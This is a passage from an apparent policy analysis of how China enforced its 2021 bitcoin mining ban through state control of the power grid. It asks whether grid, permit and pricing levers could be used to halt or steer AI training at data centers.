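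The world total can be used to check this without relying on addresses. If China had 46% of the computing and nothing changed elsewhere, a 38% fall in the total would mean that about 83% of Chinese mining stopped (0.38 ÷ 0.46). But China's share had been declining since 2019 and may have been nearer 38% by June, in which case almost all of its mining stopped. New machines abroad would also have offset part of the Chinese loss. The power cuts therefore probably stopped at least four-fifths of Chinese mining for a few weeks.

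Outsiders could see the effect of China's mining ban within days because bitcoin's ledger is public. They could not check a halt on AI training the same way, because a training run leaves no public trace until the lab releases the model.

### Mining that went underground

The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, when China had about 40 EH/s. That was already more than half of its pre-ban level of roughly 70 EH/s, calculated from Cambridge's figures for early 2021.

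More recent estimates come from Luxor, a mining services company that publishes the Hashrate Index. Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of control software of the kind it makes, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports Luxor's estimate that China had 14.05% of the world's hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the latest estimate, 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s.

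China's hidden miners do more computing than its open industry did in early 2021, and the country still ranks third in the world in mining. They may well use less electricity than that industry did, since the best machines now do at least twice as much computing per watt.

Covert miners escape notice mainly by staying small. The Cambridge researchers list off-grid electricity and scattered sites among the main methods. Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) describes others posing as data researchers and storage facilities. Some mines belonged to the state. In November 2021, the NDRC announced it would focus on industrial-scale mining and state-owned entities, according to Ouyang's *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation* (2021).

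Officials have kept looking for crypto miners. Zhejiang and Hainan charged miners more for power, and Shandong set up a hotline for citizens to report suspected mines, according to PYMNTS's *China’s Zhejiang Province Hikes Electric Rates for Crypto Miners*. In June 2022, Shanghai's economy and planning commissions told every data center operator in the city to check its sites and customers for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher power prices and a mark against their credit records.

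In December 2025 a new crackdown began in Xinjiang. Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had stopped. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) cites industry sources who put the loss in hash rate at up to 100 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) used network data to estimate a loss of about 20 EH/s. Philpot thinks enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing China's total hash rate, but bitcoin's price has also halved since October 2025, and miners in most countries are switching off old machines.

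The government has never lifted the ban. A February 2026 notice keeps it in place and orders the remaining mines to close, according to Reed Smith's *China’s new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation, stablecoins and other virtual currency*.

### Why officials could use the grid

Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver electricity to nearly all of mainland China. A third, owned by Inner Mongolia's government, serves most of that region. The Communist Party appoints the senior managers of all three, so a utility that refused an order from the planning agency would be defying its own owner.

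On paper, Chinese utilities have a duty to serve much like that of American ones. Article 29 of the Electricity Law requires them to supply customers without interruption while the system is working normally. After giving notice, they may cut a customer off for repairs, lawful rationing or illegal use of electricity. A customer who objects can complain to the electricity authorities, but these were part of the government that wanted the mines closed. Sichuan's officials acted against the mines before there was a national rule against mining, and after the rule was in place, courts declined to enforce mining contracts.

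Provinces also decide which projects get permits and have some control over electricity prices. Beijing gave them a reason to use both powers when, according to Xinhua, it made the ban on new mines part of how it assesses local governments on saving energy. Provinces already had energy targets, and each mine they closed helped meet them. Shanghai's 2021 pricing rules let the city penalize industries that the state wants to phase out by charging them more for electricity.

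Mining had support only from some local governments, which had offered miners cheap power and tax breaks to attract business. The central government saw mining as an industry that burned coal, threatened its financial controls and employed few people. In November 2021, the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, for taking bribes and supporting mining companies, among other violations.

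### Would it work on AI data centers?

An AI halt would be much harder politically, because China's leaders want more AI computing. Even the 2021 notice told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, so that closing mines wouldn't hurt those industries. The top leaders would have to reverse their support for AI computing, and local governments that had invested in AI companies would want exemptions.

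AI training sites would be easier to find than cryptocurrency mines. Each mining machine works alone, so a miner can spread a thousand of them over a dozen sheds. A frontier lab can't scatter its chips like that, because they need very fast connections to each other during training. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would be impossible to hide from the company that supplies its power. But if Beijing banned only training, a lab wouldn't need to disguise its building the way miners do, because it would still be a lawful data center.

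The main practical difference between cryptocurrency mines and AI data centers is backup power. A miner who loses electricity loses only income, so few mines pay for generators. China's design standard for data centers calls for batteries and about 12 hours of generator fuel at sites in the highest class. Such a site could keep running for hours after State Grid cut its power, so officials would also have to ban the use of generators. Since May 2025, national rules have also let wind and solar farms supply a single customer over a private line, which could reduce the grid company's control, as hydropower that bypassed it did in Sichuan.

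Miners could load their machines onto trucks and start again in Kazakhstan. An AI cluster depends on its cooling and cabling, and moving one would take months. The chips would therefore still be in place when the power came back, making a halt easier to undo. However, a lab could copy a half-trained model abroad and continue training it on rented chips, if it could find enough of them.

Much of China's AI computing belongs to a few large companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and to state-owned telecom carriers. Cutting power to one of Alibaba's data centers might also take down shops, payments and government services, whereas a bitcoin mine has no local users. But these companies depend on official goodwill and would probably obey an informal instruction, so the government might never need to cut their power. Doing so would be more useful against a smaller company that had ignored such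 an instruction.

### How power policy steers AI data centers now

Officials already use electricity to influence where companies put AI data centers and which chips they buy. A developer can't start building until the project passes an energy-saving review. Since 2022, a national program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has directed data centers toward eight hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap land and renewable power. A 2024 plan set a target for new data centers in these hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025.

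Chongqing's plan for a new energy and computing hub (2026) shows how a local government applies this. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, wants access to 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s by the usual way of counting. Part of it will come from sites in Xinjiang, where companies are to build clusters of at least 10,000 chips. In 2021, authorities in Xinjiang told power plants to stop supplying cryptocurrency miners. Chongqing's planning commission shares responsibility for the Xinjiang project, and its counterpart in Sichuan signed the order against the 26 companies.

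Officials can use electricity prices to reward companies as well as penalize them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centers, but only if they used Chinese chips. To penalize companies, officials can use local surcharges like Shanghai's or the NDRC's October 2021 notice on coal power prices, which let market prices move up to 20% above or below a benchmark but exempted energy-intensive companies from the upper limit. Those companies have traditionally been in industries such as steel, cement and chemicals, but officials could extend the category to data centers.

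Higher electricity prices alone wouldn't stop a frontier lab from training. An H100 equivalent draws 1.1 kilowatts, so running one all year uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $580 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price would add $580 a year for a chip that costs $25,000 or more, and a lab would pay it. The same increase might close a miner, which spends most of its income on electricity.
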